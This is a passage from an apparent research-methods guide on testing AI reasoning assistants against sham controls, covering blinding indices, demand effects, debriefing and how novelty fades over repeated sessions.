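| Different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ reliably. The right explanations raised confidence (p = 0.002), and the effect of the mismatched ones fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ reliably between the two kinds of explanation (p = 0.12). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence and its content didn't, but the lack of a reliable difference doesn't show that the two kinds had the same effect.

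The bigger limitation is that the judges were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and Lukassen and colleagues call for studies with people. Their experiment shows how to build a content-matched control, but it can't show how much a person's confidence rises because an AI has offered an explanation. They cite work by Joe Shymanski and colleagues in which human users found empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones. Belief changes satisfaction more easily than it changes most outcomes, so that result doesn't show whether the explanations affected people's decisions.

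Mismatched text also works only if the items are alike. One week of electricity use looks much like another, but a question about asteroids would be an obvious mistake in a discussion of bus lanes. For the argument checker, researchers could instead give both versions serious questions, with one prompting users for reasons the argument might fail and the other for reasons it might hold.

Locher and colleagues describe a psychotherapy trial that used this method. Patients with panic disorder learned breathing exercises that either raised or lowered the carbon dioxide in their breath. Neither exercise worked better than the other, and the researchers credited the benefits to what the exercises had in common. With the argument checker, both versions would be equally believable, but equal results could also mean that both kinds of question help.

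### A worked case: taking the AI away

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* whether a few minutes of AI help leave people worse at solving problems alone. An expectancy effect could exaggerate harm in this kind of study, because people who lose an assistant they were relying on may feel let down and try less hard. Their lower scores would then look like a loss of ability.

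In the first experiment, 354 people recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with each problem and its solution already loaded. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group (d = −0.45, 95% confidence interval −0.69 to −0.22), and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

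The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People in the AI group could get three right by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so weak solvers were more likely to remain in the AI group than in the control group.

As a rough estimate, if everyone excluded would have solved 20% of the final problems, the averages for the complete groups would be about 0.56 and 0.60, a gap of 0.04 instead of 0.17. The exclusions may have distorted the result less than this, because some of those excluded may have failed only the attention check and could have been good at fractions.

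Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and changed the design for a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help. The researchers excluded anyone who solved none of them or failed the attention check, which removed 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. The control group also got a sidebar, which showed the solutions to the three easy problems and disappeared at the same point as the AI. This time the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group solved 77% (d = −0.20, 95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.03). The difference in skipping was no longer reliable.

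The effect was less than half as large in the second experiment, but we can't tell whether this was because of the new exclusion rule or the sidebar, since Liu and colleagues introduced both at once. Chance may also have contributed, since the two estimates differ by 0.25 with an interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.54, which includes zero. The researchers also began encouraging the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, but gave the AI group no such advice. This may have raised the control group's scores and kept the gap from shrinking further.

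The sidebar makes the interfaces more alike, but it does little to match expectations. The control group had already seen the solutions it contained, so they had no reason to expect much from it or to miss it. Participants also knew whether they were in the "self-learning" or "AI-assisted" condition. Some of the remaining gap could therefore reflect the AI-assisted group's disappointment or annoyance at losing the AI, although their having had less practice at solving problems is at least as plausible an explanation.

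In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the control group's sidebar contained general tips, such as ruling out answers with one wrong detail, which makes this control closer to a checklist. The AI group solved 76% of the final questions and the control group 89% (d = −0.42). If the tips helped, some of the gap comes from the control group doing better than it would have alone, rather than from harm to the AI group.

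A closer match would give both groups GPT-5 in the same sidebar, let it give answers to one group but only hints to the other, and remove it from both at the same time. The second experiment gives some idea of what this might show. People who said they had mainly asked for hints solved 0.76 of the final problems, about the same as the control group, while those who had mainly asked for answers solved 0.65. But participants chose how to use the AI. Those who said they hadn't used it solved 0.89, far more than the control group. Ignoring the assistant is unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably stronger to begin with, and the three easy problems didn't reveal it.

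### Whether to remove expectation at all

A university deciding whether to buy the argument checker wants to know whether students will reason better with it than they do now, and may not mind if some of the benefit comes from their belief in it. The right control is therefore usual practice, and the researchers should describe the checker to participants as the university would describe it to students. A scientist who wants to know whether questions about assumptions improve reasoning needs to compare the checker with a version that lacks those questions, and participants need to expect as much benefit from that version as from the full one.

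Psychotherapy researchers have had a similar disagreement. Locher and colleagues report that some researchers consider no treatment or usual care the proper comparison for establishing that a therapy works. Locher and colleagues object that such comparisons overestimate the therapy's benefits and can't identify which parts of it matter. Their objection is strong against claims about a particular technique but weaker for a buyer, who benefits from a lasting gain even if it comes from belief.

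However, buyers can't be sure that the benefit will last. Enthusiasm may be greater in a trial than in everyday use, and people who believe in a tool may also accept more of its bad advice. The university might also get the same benefit for less. *Perceptions of Brain Training* raises the possibility of deliberately using expectations to improve training. If students do better because they feel confident and take their time, a teacher with a printed checklist may achieve that without AI.

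Lutz and colleagues, who include staff of the digital therapeutics company Click Therapeutics, suggest testing low-risk products with minimal controls first, then in large studies of everyday use. This approach is a reasonable way to find out whether people are better off with a product, but it can't support an advertisement that credits the benefit to a special method.

Researchers can answer both questions by randomly assigning people to use the assistant, use a version without its questions, or continue with usual practice. They can also vary how the tool is described to people independently of which tool they get. If researchers can include only one control group, they should choose it to fit the claim. They should compare the assistant with usual practice to test "students who use our assistant reason better", and with the same assistant minus the questions to test "our questions improve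 reasoning".

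## Hiding the condition and the hypothesis from participants

A sham works as a control only while the people using it think they may have the real assistant. Participants can also find out what the researchers hope to show, which is a separate problem. Someone may guess that the study tests whether an assistant improves reasoning without realising that their own version lacks the questions about assumptions. Someone else may notice from a friend's screen that the two versions differ without knowing which is supposed to work better. Hiding the condition helps keep expectations equal between groups, and hiding the hypothesis limits demand effects.

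### Keeping the condition hidden

The precautions begin with the recruitment advert, because a suggestive one, like the brain-training flyer at George Mason University, raises people's expectations before they are randomly assigned to groups. For the argument checker, researchers could advertise "a study of how people judge written arguments" and leave out any claim that AI will improve people's thinking.

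Everyone who gets an assistant should read the same description of it, such as "This AI assistant will ask you questions about each argument." This describes both the real version, which asks about hidden assumptions, and the sham, which asks what the passage says. The description also avoids the word "new", because Ma and colleagues found that this label affected people's judgments even when they were comfortable with technology. Recruiting experienced users therefore won't prevent the effect.

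The consent form has to describe what participants will do and what risks they face, but it doesn't have to identify the versions. "People in this study use different versions of the software, and we will explain the differences at the end" is honest and gives participants little to look for. "Some people will get a version without its most useful feature" is equally honest, but it gives everyone a reason to check whether they have that version.

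Each participant should use only one version of the tool. Researchers need fewer participants if everyone tries both versions, but then everyone sees exactly what the researchers are comparing. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) points out that people who see a single condition get no information about which condition it is.

Testing people before and after they use the tool also gives them a clue to the hypothesis. Martin Orne, the psychologist who introduced the idea that participants pick up such clues, wrote in 1962 that "even the dullest college student" expects a change when the same test comes before and after a treatment (quoted in Corneille and Lush, *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*). Despite this drawback, a first test may still be worth including because it makes the comparison more precise.

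Orne also counted campus rumours among the cues that can reveal a study's hypothesis. Friends in different groups may compare what they saw on their screens afterwards, so researchers should ask participants not to discuss the study until it ends, or recruit people who are unlikely to know each other.

Anyone who talks to participants should also be unaware of who has which version. Corneille and Lush describe a 2012 experiment by Doyen and colleagues in which participants who saw cues related to old age walked faster or slower depending on which effect the experimenter expected. The simplest protection is to have the software assign versions at random and show all the instructions on screen. Whoever answers questions such as "Is it supposed to ask me that?" still needs a standard reply and should not see the chat logs, which would reveal the version.

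Kolahi, Bang and Park's *Towards a proposal for assessment of blinding success in clinical trials* recommends that researchers state exactly who did not know the assignment, whether participants, the staff who deliver the treatment, data collectors, scorers or analysts. The term "double-blind" isn't enough, because doctors and textbooks disagree about what it means. The paper also mentions a precaution in which the people who write up the results write two drafts, one for each possibility, before learning which group had the treatment.

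### When participants can see what they have

People without a tool will notice that they don't have one, however carefully a study is run. *A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy*, a small trial from 2026, compared a treatment for nerve pain with a sham and with usual care. Six of the 11 people in the treatment group and six of the 11 in the sham group thought they had received the real treatment. All ten people in the usual-care group knew which group they were in.

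The same will happen with the argument checker if a third group continues with its usual practice. A comparison with a plain chatbot can't be fully blind either, because people can see whether the software asks questions or gives answers. In these cases, the realistic aim is for people to expect as much from their own condition as from the alternative, because knowing which one they have then does much less harm.

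Researchers could introduce both the assistant and a printed checklist as "a method for examining arguments", describe them at the same length, and avoid saying which one they built. They can also wait until the end of the study to tell the checklist group that others had an AI, so that the group has less reason to feel disadvantaged. If expectations still differ, the result combines the effects of the tool and the difference in expectations, and researchers should describe it that way.

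### Asking people what they expect

Researchers should ask about expected benefit after the instructions and before the scored task, because later answers will partly reflect how the task went. The instructions should include a practice item that participants complete with their assigned version of the tool. If everyone has only read the same description, the groups' expectations can differ only by chance, and researchers can't tell from the answers whether the sham is less convincing.

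Two questions are enough to measure how much a participant expects the assistant to help: "How many of the 20 items do you expect to get right with this assistant?" and "How many would you get right without it?" The expected benefit is the first answer minus the second. Researchers can compare the average expected benefit in the two groups and report a confidence interval for the difference, since a small study could easily miss a difference that matters.

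Expectations can still diverge between groups during the task. Kolahi and colleagues describe a method by Rees and colleagues, who compare how much beliefs change in each group between the start and end of a trial. Asking participants about their beliefs six times gave results that did not differ significantly from asking twice. This is useful because every extra question draws attention to the issue.

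Even one question about how much the assistant will help may reveal the hypothesis, because it suggests that the assistant ought to help. Researchers can mix the question with others about tiredness and difficulty, or ask it of only a randomly chosen half of the participants and check whether that half scores differently.

### Asking people to guess their condition

After collecting all the other measures, researchers can explain that some people had a version without the main feature and ask each person which version they think they used. The options should include "don't know". Kolahi and colleagues suggest that researchers can also ask people how certain they are, and can ask those who answer "don't know" a second time to choose a version.

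Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, introduced an index that turns the guesses into one number for each arm, or group, of a trial:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone in the arm

The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if correct and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone guesses wrongly. People who are unsure count only in the denominator. Suppose 100 people use each version of the argument checker:

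| Arm | Guessed real | Guessed sham | Unsure | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real assistant | 60 | 20 | 20 | (60 − 20) / 100 | 0.40 |
| Sham assistant | 55 | 25 | 20 | (25 − 55) / 100 | −0.30 |

Many researchers treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing, as in *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials. By that rule, the blinding failed in the real arm, and people in the sham arm were systematically wrong. A simpler explanation for both values is that most people thought they had the real assistant whichever version they used. The share who thought so was almost the same in both arms (60% and 55%).

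The sum of the two indices, here 0.10, shows how much the beliefs in the two arms differ. To see why this matters, suppose that thinking one has the real assistant adds *b* items to a person's score, thinking one has the sham takes *b* away, and being unsure does nothing. Belief then raises the average by 0.40*b* in the real arm and by 0.30*b* in the sham arm, so the bias in the comparison is

0.40*b* − 0.30*b* = 0.10*b*

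If *b* is half an item, the bias is 0.05 items, which is negligible. If the sham were easy to spot and both indices were 0.40, belief would raise the real arm's average by 0.2 items and lower the sham arm's by 0.2. That would create a gap of 0.4 items, compared with the real assistant's whole advantage of 0.5 items over its sham in the running example.

*Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios* (Bang, 2016) simulated trials with 500 people per arm in which beliefs shifted outcomes by an average of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. When 60% of each arm guessed correctly and 20% wrongly, a treatment with no effect appeared to help by 0.16 standard deviations. This bias disappeared when 60% of each arm thought they had the treatment, a pattern Bang calls wishful thinking. But if the treatment worked and belief also magnified its effect, wishful thinking left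 a bias of up to 0.07.

The blinding index for one arm of a trial can be misleading. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) discusses a study in which nearly everyone thought they had real acupuncture, including 19 of the 21 people who had the sham version. All 42 people who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, which gave that arm an index of 1. On its own, that index would look like a complete failure of blinding.

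They also examined a trial in which cardiologists guessed whether an AI or a sonographer had made the initial interpretation of a scan. The indices were 0.07 and 0.09 over about 3,500 guesses, so they could barely tell. The cardiologists saw only the finished interpretation, though, and someone who talks to an assistant for half an hour has much more evidence to guess from.

*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* criticises Bang's index for assuming that guesses will split evenly if blinding is perfect. People's prior beliefs can tilt their guesses, and AI's reputation makes this likely. This is a good reason not to judge either arm's index alone, but a tilt that is the same in both arms cancels out when the two indices are added.

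An index can also be low when everyone who guesses is right. If 15 people in each arm guess correctly and the other 85 say they don't know, both indices are 0.15 and pass the usual threshold. The sum of the indices is also uncertain. In the argument-checker example, its 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.33, so even with 100 people per arm, researchers can't rule out a moderate difference in beliefs. They should therefore publish the counts as well as the indices.

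Participants who make similar guesses about their condition may still have different expectations, because a person may suspect that their version is the sham and still expect it to help. Researchers therefore need to ask participants both which version they think they have and how much they expect it to help.

### Why late guesses may reflect the result

Suppose the two versions are so alike that nobody can tell them apart. People who feel that the test went well assume they had the real assistant, and everyone else assumes they had the sham. If the real assistant works, perhaps 70 of its 100 users feel that the test went well, compared with 50 of the 100 using the sham. The indices would be

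real arm: (70 − 30) / 100 = 0.40

sham arm: (50 − 50) / 100 = 0

This looks like a failure of blinding, though the disguise was perfect and the guesses differ only because the assistant helped.

Kolahi and colleagues report that researchers disagree about timing for this reason. Some prefer to ask early, because they regard a guess at the end as a hunch about whether the treatment worked. Others prefer to wait, because participants can discover their condition at any point. In one trial that Kolahi and colleagues describe, patients had real or sham acupuncture after having a wisdom tooth removed. The treatment made no significant difference to pain, but patients who thought they had received real acupuncture reported less pain than those who thought they hadn't. Their belief may have eased the pain, or patients in less pain may have concluded that the acupuncture was real.

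Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing the sham before the study. Kolahi and colleagues describe asking volunteers who won't take part in the study to tell the real treatment from the sham. For the argument checker, researchers could show these volunteers short transcripts from both versions and ask which assistant is meant to improve reasoning. The volunteers haven't taken a test, so they have no results that could influence their guesses.

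During the study, researchers can ask participants why they guessed a particular condition. "The questions were pointless" suggests that the sham was unconvincing, while "I got most of them right" suggests that the participant inferred the condition from the result. However, participants may have come up with these reasons after guessing.

Kolahi and colleagues wanted CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting trials, to require a test of blinding. They cite a review in which only 31 of 1,599 medical trials reported one. The 2010 revision of CONSORT instead dropped its item on such tests, citing a lack of evidence for them and doubts about whether any of them is valid. Those doubts are a good reason not to require trials to reach a set score on the index, but a weaker reason to stop asking participants which condition they think they were in, since it is useful to know if nearly everyone recognises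 a sham because its questions are silly.

### Whether knowing the hypothesis changes the results

Participants will often guess what a test of a reasoning aid is for. If software asks questions about an argument and a reasoning test follows, most people will assume the software is supposed to help. The evidence conflicts on how much this matters.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* found a small average shift towards the hypothesis (g = 0.21) across 252 effects, but the effects varied a great deal. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects is about 0.33, combining variation between and within studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them go against the hypothesis, so demand characteristics can hide a real benefit as well as create a false one.

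Online experiments have mostly found no demand effects. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some participants the hypothesis, and this didn't change their responses. Those participants had taken in what they read, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

In five surveys with more than 12,000 people, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments, including one on whether people prefer a news story from an outlet that favours their party. Telling some participants what the researchers expected did not, on average, make the usual effect larger. Telling some people to expect an effect in one direction and others to expect the opposite did not shift the results towards either hypothesis.

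They then offered a bonus of 25 cents to people whose answers supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and about five in another. In samples from a survey company, it had no detectable effect. Many people had not absorbed the hypothesis. About a third picked it from a list without being told what it was, and in the first two surveys, stating it plainly raised that share by only 10 to 22 points.

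People may be much keener to please when they are face to face with a researcher. Dell and colleagues had interviewers show people in Bangalore the same 21-second music video on two identical phones and say that one phone used "my new player". Of 200 people, 103 preferred the phone said to have the interviewer's player, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. The imbalance was greatest, at 35 to 7, when a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator.

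The researchers then made the interviewer's video visibly worse, with a lower resolution and half the frame rate. When the interviewer didn't claim either video as her own, four rickshaw drivers preferred the bad one and 38 preferred the good one. When the foreign interviewer claimed the bad one, 27 preferred it and 19 preferred the good one. University students were less easily swayed, but ten out of 50 chose the bad video when the interviewer claimed it, compared with one out of 50 when she didn't.

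These numbers probably don't measure politeness alone, because the phrase "my new player" also told people that the player was new. All the participants were men, each interview lasted two or three minutes, and there were only two interviewers. The size of the effect may be quite different in a university laboratory. Still, a developer who demonstrates the argument checker in person and then asks whether it helped takes a similar risk.

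The findings may conflict partly because online participants are anonymous. Pleasing the researcher also takes more skill in some studies than in others. A participant can easily say that one video looks better. In a survey experiment where each person sees one condition, a helpful participant has to work out which answer the researcher expects in that condition. On a reasoning test, they would have to find flaws they can't see, though they could try harder.

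Another difference is how obvious the hypothesis is to begin with. Woodley and colleagues, like Mummolo and Peterson, compared people who had heard the hypothesis with people who hadn't. If nearly everyone has already guessed the hypothesis, announcing it will change little, even if demand has affected every answer.

Mummolo and Peterson found that people who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment in a survey did not show reliably larger effects in the next. Even on pessimistic assumptions, they estimate that demand inflated a typical effect of about 18 percentage points by two or three points. This result is less reassuring for studies of reasoning aids, because their purpose is easier to guess than that of many political surveys.

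There is little evidence about demand characteristics in everyday settings, where people might use an assistant for weeks. *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings* (McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton, 2012) found only seven eligible studies, and their designs were poor.

For the argument checker, demand effects are probably a small problem for test scores collected online but a serious one for ratings that its developer collects in person. It helps more to have someone else run the sessions, and to make sure nobody calls the tool "our assistant", than to invent an elaborate cover story, which is rarely worth the trouble.

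Asking participants afterwards what they thought the study was about is a poor way to check whether they knew the hypothesis. Corneille and Lush cite a 2008 experiment by Nichols and Maner in which participants were told the hypothesis at the start, yet none admitted to knowing it when interviewed afterwards. Other participants may claim they knew all along when they only worked it out from the question.

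As a different check, Orne proposed describing the procedure to people who don't go through it and asking how they would respond. Researchers could show outsiders the argument checker's description and ask them to fill in the questionnaire as if they had used it. If their imagined ratings match those of actual users, the users' ratings are weak evidence of what using the checker was like.

### Bounding demand by pushing people both ways

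Researchers can also deliberately pressure participants and measure how much their behaviour changes. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, did this with about 19,000 people in 11 standard economics tasks, such as sharing money or working for pay. They told some participants that the researchers wanted or expected them to do more than they normally would, and told others that the researchers wanted or expected them to do less. If participants feel less pressure in an ordinary study than these instructions create, their natural behaviour lies between the two results.

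With the argument checker, researchers would push both groups both ways. They could tell half of each group "We expect people who see these instructions to score higher than they normally would" and tell the other half "lower". Suppose the average scores are:

| | Told to expect higher scores | Told to expect lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Real assistant | 13.4 | 12.9 |
| Sham assistant | 12.9 | 12.5 |

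Demand could have made the assistant look better or worse than it is. The smallest advantage consistent with these scores comes from comparing the real assistant under downward pressure with the sham under upward pressure, and the largest comes from the reverse:

smallest advantage = 12.9 − 12.9 = 0

largest advantage = 13.4 − 12.5 = 0.9

Without any deliberate push, the advantage was 0.5. These pushes moved scores by only 0.4 or 0.5 items, about 0.15 standard deviations, but that was enough to make the bounds include zero. Sampling error would widen the bounds further.

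Pushes of that size are realistic. When de Quidt and colleagues only told participants what they expected, the groups pushed upward and downward differed by about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. When they said that participants would "do us a favor" by doing more or less than usual, the difference ranged from 0.25 to 1 standard deviation. The 2018 published version of *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* reports bounds that average 0.13 standard deviations and concludes that typical demand effects are probably modest.

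The method assumes that people on average don't do the opposite of what the researchers ask. In a check, about 5% of participants did the opposite. The bounds are also conservative, because they allow for demand lowering scores in one group while raising them in the other. Another reason to give everyone the same description is that if both groups feel the same pressure, it shifts both averages equally and cancels out of the comparison.

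Bounding suits ratings better than reasoning tests. People can easily lower a test score on purpose but can't raise it at will, so pushing them to score lower may produce very low scores and bounds too wide to be useful. Paying for correct answers may not prevent this, since de Quidt and colleagues found little sign that people were less sensitive to demand when real money was involved. Telling people to expect higher scores may also make them sincerely more hopeful, in which case the bounds include some placebo effect as well as demand.

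Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested a worst case by pushing participants in opposite directions in the two conditions. They could not eliminate or reverse any of four well-known behavioural effects, either in the laboratory or online. When the true difference was zero, however, they did create false positives in the larger online samples. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this kind of evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough. That is reassuring about large effects, but demand could more easily produce a small false one, such as an assistant beating its sham by 0.17 standard deviations.

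### Deception, debriefing and openly disclosed shams

Most of these precautions require researchers to withhold information, but not to lie. The shared description is true of both assistants, and the consent form states that versions differ, so participants can knowingly agree to wait for an explanation. Placebo studies usually do require a lie, such as telling people that a cap of electrodes will sharpen their vision, and so do rigged tests that convince people they have improved.

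Corneille and Lush note that deception has a long history in social psychology but raises ethical problems that neighbouring fields have long considered unacceptable. Mummolo and Peterson add the practical objection that if knowing the hypothesis hardly changes people's answers, there is little reason to deceive them about it. Deception also fails quite often. For example, fewer than half of Kloft and colleagues' participants said they had fully believed in the fake AI. Researchers studying the effects of false belief may have no alternative to deception, but those testing whether a product works can nearly always describe their sham truthfully, so they would find it hard to justify lying.

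Researchers should debrief participants after the last measurement, including any delayed unaided test. They should tell participants which version they used, what it lacked and why they couldn't be told earlier, and let them withdraw their data. They should explain any false feedback especially clearly, because people who still believe that a sham made them better at spotting bad arguments may trust their own judgment too much. Doing badly on a rigged test may also make people doubt their judgment more than they should.

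Participants who are debriefed early can reveal the study's conditions and hypothesis to people who have yet to take part. If participants know each other, researchers can send the explanation to everyone when the study ends. If any feedback could upset or mislead someone in the meantime, researchers should correct it right away.

Researchers can avoid secrecy by using an open sham, a tool whose users are told that it lacks the active ingredient. An open sham can show whether a routine helps in itself. If people who know that their assistant only asks what the passage says still find more flaws than people with no tool, slowing down and putting thoughts into words may be enough to help them. The result needs an objective test, because open placebos in medicine have improved people's reports of how they feel much more than they have improved objective measures.

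An open sham can't replace a concealed one in a placebo-controlled study. People who know that the tool's main feature is missing have less reason to expect help, so the groups' expectations differ again, which the sham was supposed to prevent. Researchers also can't use an open sham to study the effects of a false belief, because telling participants about the sham corrects the belief.

Researchers can compromise by telling everyone that they have an even chance of getting the sham assistant, without revealing who has it. This involves no lie, and both groups start with the same expectations. However, people may look harder for signs that they have the sham, and the study may measure the real assistant's benefit among people who expect less from it than paying customers would.

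## Running the test long enough for novelty to fade

Even when two groups believe equally in their tools, a short study shows only how people perform while the tools are new. Long, Gero and Chilton (2024), in *Not Just Novelty*, note that most controlled studies of AI workflows last 30 to 60 minutes. By the tenth session, someone who uses the argument-checking assistant every week for a term may be bored with its questions, much better at answering them, or no longer taking part.

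### Four changes that a single session mixes together

Over repeated sessions, four things can change the gap in scores between a tool's users and a control group that takes the same tests:

| What changes | Usual effect on the gap | What helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty wears off | Starts high, falls, then levels off | An equally new sham whose users' scores fall in the same way |
| People learn to use the tool | Starts low, rises, then levels off | Practice sessions before the first scored test |
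| People get better at the test | Little change if both groups improve equally; shrinks if tool users are already near the top score | A control group that takes every test |
| People drop out | Rises or falls, depending on who leaves | Early scores of those who left and those who stayed |

The gap in a first session is roughly

gap = lasting benefit + novelty − points lost to unfamiliarity

A gap of 2.0 points in the first session could come from a lasting benefit of 1.1 points and a novelty effect of 0.9. It could also come from a lasting benefit of 2.6 and a novelty effect of 0.3, less 0.9 points lost while people learn to use the tool. After a month, the gap would have fallen to 1.1 in the first case and risen to 2.6 in the second.

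In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) had to account for both novelty effects and "primacy", their term for engagement that grows as people adopt a technology, in Microsoft's online experiments. Both can occur with the same product, as *Gamification suffers from the novelty effect but benefits from the familiarization effect* (2022) found in a long-term study of programming students.

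Dropout can create a trend even if the tool's effect on each person never changes. Suppose half of the assistant's users gain 2 points from it and the other half gain 0.4, an average of 1.2. If half of the second group leaves by week 6, the average among the remaining users rises to about 1.5, and the assistant seems to have become more useful.

Demand effects can also fade with repetition. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), fewer people stood up immediately in the second session with a robot that encouraged them to move. The researchers suggest that the novelty had worn off and that people may be politer to a stranger than to someone they have met before.

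### Clark's argument about new teaching media

In 1983 the education researcher Richard Clark argued that films, computers and other media don't in themselves improve learning. When students learned more from a new medium, Clark thought it was usually because the lesson used a better teaching method or different content, and because students tried harder when the medium was new. The gain from that extra effort should then shrink as students get used to the medium.

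Robert Kozma replied in 1991 that media have distinct properties that can affect learning when teachers combine them with suitable methods. A chatbot, unlike a printed card, can respond to what a student has just written, which makes some new teaching methods possible. Kozma's argument is a good reason not to dismiss every gain from a new medium, but it doesn't show how much of any particular gain will last. Smaller gains in longer studies don't prove that fading novelty caused the difference, because long and short studies often also differ in their tests and control groups.

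Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, applied Clark's criticism to research on ChatGPT by examining the 62 articles behind a meta-analysis that had found a large average benefit for students (g = 0.70). In only six of the 63 comparisons did both groups clearly have the same teaching methods, the same practice on the test and the same learning time. Many of the others were reported in too little detail to judge, and 43 of the 63 would qualify if every unclear case counted as matched.

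Unequal practice matters especially in long studies, because small differences can build up over the weeks. Lawson and colleagues found unequal practice on the test in six of the 48 comparisons that tested learning directly, and in all six the ChatGPT group had more practice. In seven of those 48 comparisons, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test.

### What happens to AI tools over several weeks

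Interest in a chatbot can fade quickly. *Stimulating and sustaining interest in a language course* (Fryer, Ainley and colleagues, 2017) followed 122 students of English at a Japanese university for 12 weeks. The students did three speaking tasks about three weeks apart, each once with a chatbot and once with a person. Interest in the chatbot version began at about 3.8 on a six-point scale, close to the level for human partners. It had fallen below the midpoint of 3.5 by the second task and stayed there at the third. Interest in the human version didn't change reliably.

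The students had tried the chatbot three weeks before the first task, so a single introduction was not enough to prevent the drop in interest. But Fryer and colleagues also suggest that students may have come to see the chatbot as poor speaking practice, especially since they could compare it with a person. If so, their interest fell because they had learned something about the tool, and the lower rating is more accurate.

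Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a version between very warm and very cold. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points.

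The AI was equally new to everyone in this trial, so novelty alone can't explain why the gap between the warm and cold versions shrank. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. People seem to have tired of the warmth and got used to the coldness. Helpfulness ratings did not differ reliably at any stage, so an evaluator who measured only engagement would have seen a large early advantage for the warm versions that had little to do with usefulness.

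Ratings of usefulness can even rise with repeated use. Long and colleagues had 12 scientists use an AI workflow ten times over three weeks to write social media posts about their fields. Participants took 4.27 sessions on average to become familiar with it, and afterwards rated it 12.1% more useful than before. Most of the increase came from a feature that let them edit the AI's instructions. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the posts improved or people simply felt more at ease. In *Tailored to you* (2026), ratings of a chatbot's usefulness also rose slightly over repeated sessions (d = 0.12), and people became a little more inclined to take its advice.

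How often people use a tool may not show how much effort they put into it. In the 14-day study *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), participants kept opening a companion app about four times a day, but their entries became an estimated 3.4% shorter each day, which would make them about a third shorter by the end. The same change in the argument checker's chat logs could mean that users were thinking less about its questions, or that they had learned to answer briefly.

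Evidence on performance is scarcer. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, tested AI-edited videos that put a person's own face on someone exercising well. In a four-week study of 31 people, those who saw the videos outperformed a control group throughout, but they improved faster only for about the first two weeks. Participants said they had grown used to the videos, though by then they had adopted the goal as their own. An early boost from novelty can therefore leave a lasting benefit if it gets people to start practising.

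The study closest to a test of a reasoning aid found no steady decline in benefit. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether news items were real, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. The discussion raised accuracy by 22.4 percentage points in the first session, 15.3 two weeks later and 26.1 after four weeks. However, the researchers had removed the items that the AI got wrong, so the chatbot was steering people towards the right answers. This can help people however familiar the chatbot is, as long as they keep accepting its advice.

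In the same study, participants answered new items without the chatbot at the end of each session, and their accuracy fell by 15.3 points over the four weeks. Rani and colleagues suggest dependence or fatigue as the cause. Since no group spent the month without AI, harder items or declining interest in the study could also have contributed. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another ten for failing attention checks, so the results may not apply to people who found the sessions tedious.

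### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, tested whether a month of using ChatGPT changes people's abilities. They randomly assigned 30 adults to do eight activities with or without ChatGPT, two a week for four weeks. The activities included a crossword, logic problems and a trivia quiz. Everyone took the same four parts of a standard intelligence test before the month and again in the week after it.

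The ChatGPT group did better on several activities, but its test scores didn't reliably improve more than the control group's. Both groups improved on two parts of the test, arithmetic and spotting what is missing from a picture, probably because participants had done those parts before.

The study was long enough that first-day excitement is unlikely to have affected the final test, and nobody dropped out. But the control group had no tool, so the two groups may have had different expectations throughout. Those expectations could have made some ChatGPT users try harder on the final test, hiding a small loss of ability, or made others try less hard, hiding a small gain. With 15 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation in how much people improved.

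The study also can't show whether ChatGPT became less helpful over the month, because participants did each activity only once. ChatGPT's last significant advantage came in the fifth activity, a trivia quiz. The novelty may have faded after that, or ChatGPT may be more useful for trivia than for the later activities, which included a disc-moving puzzle and brainstorming.

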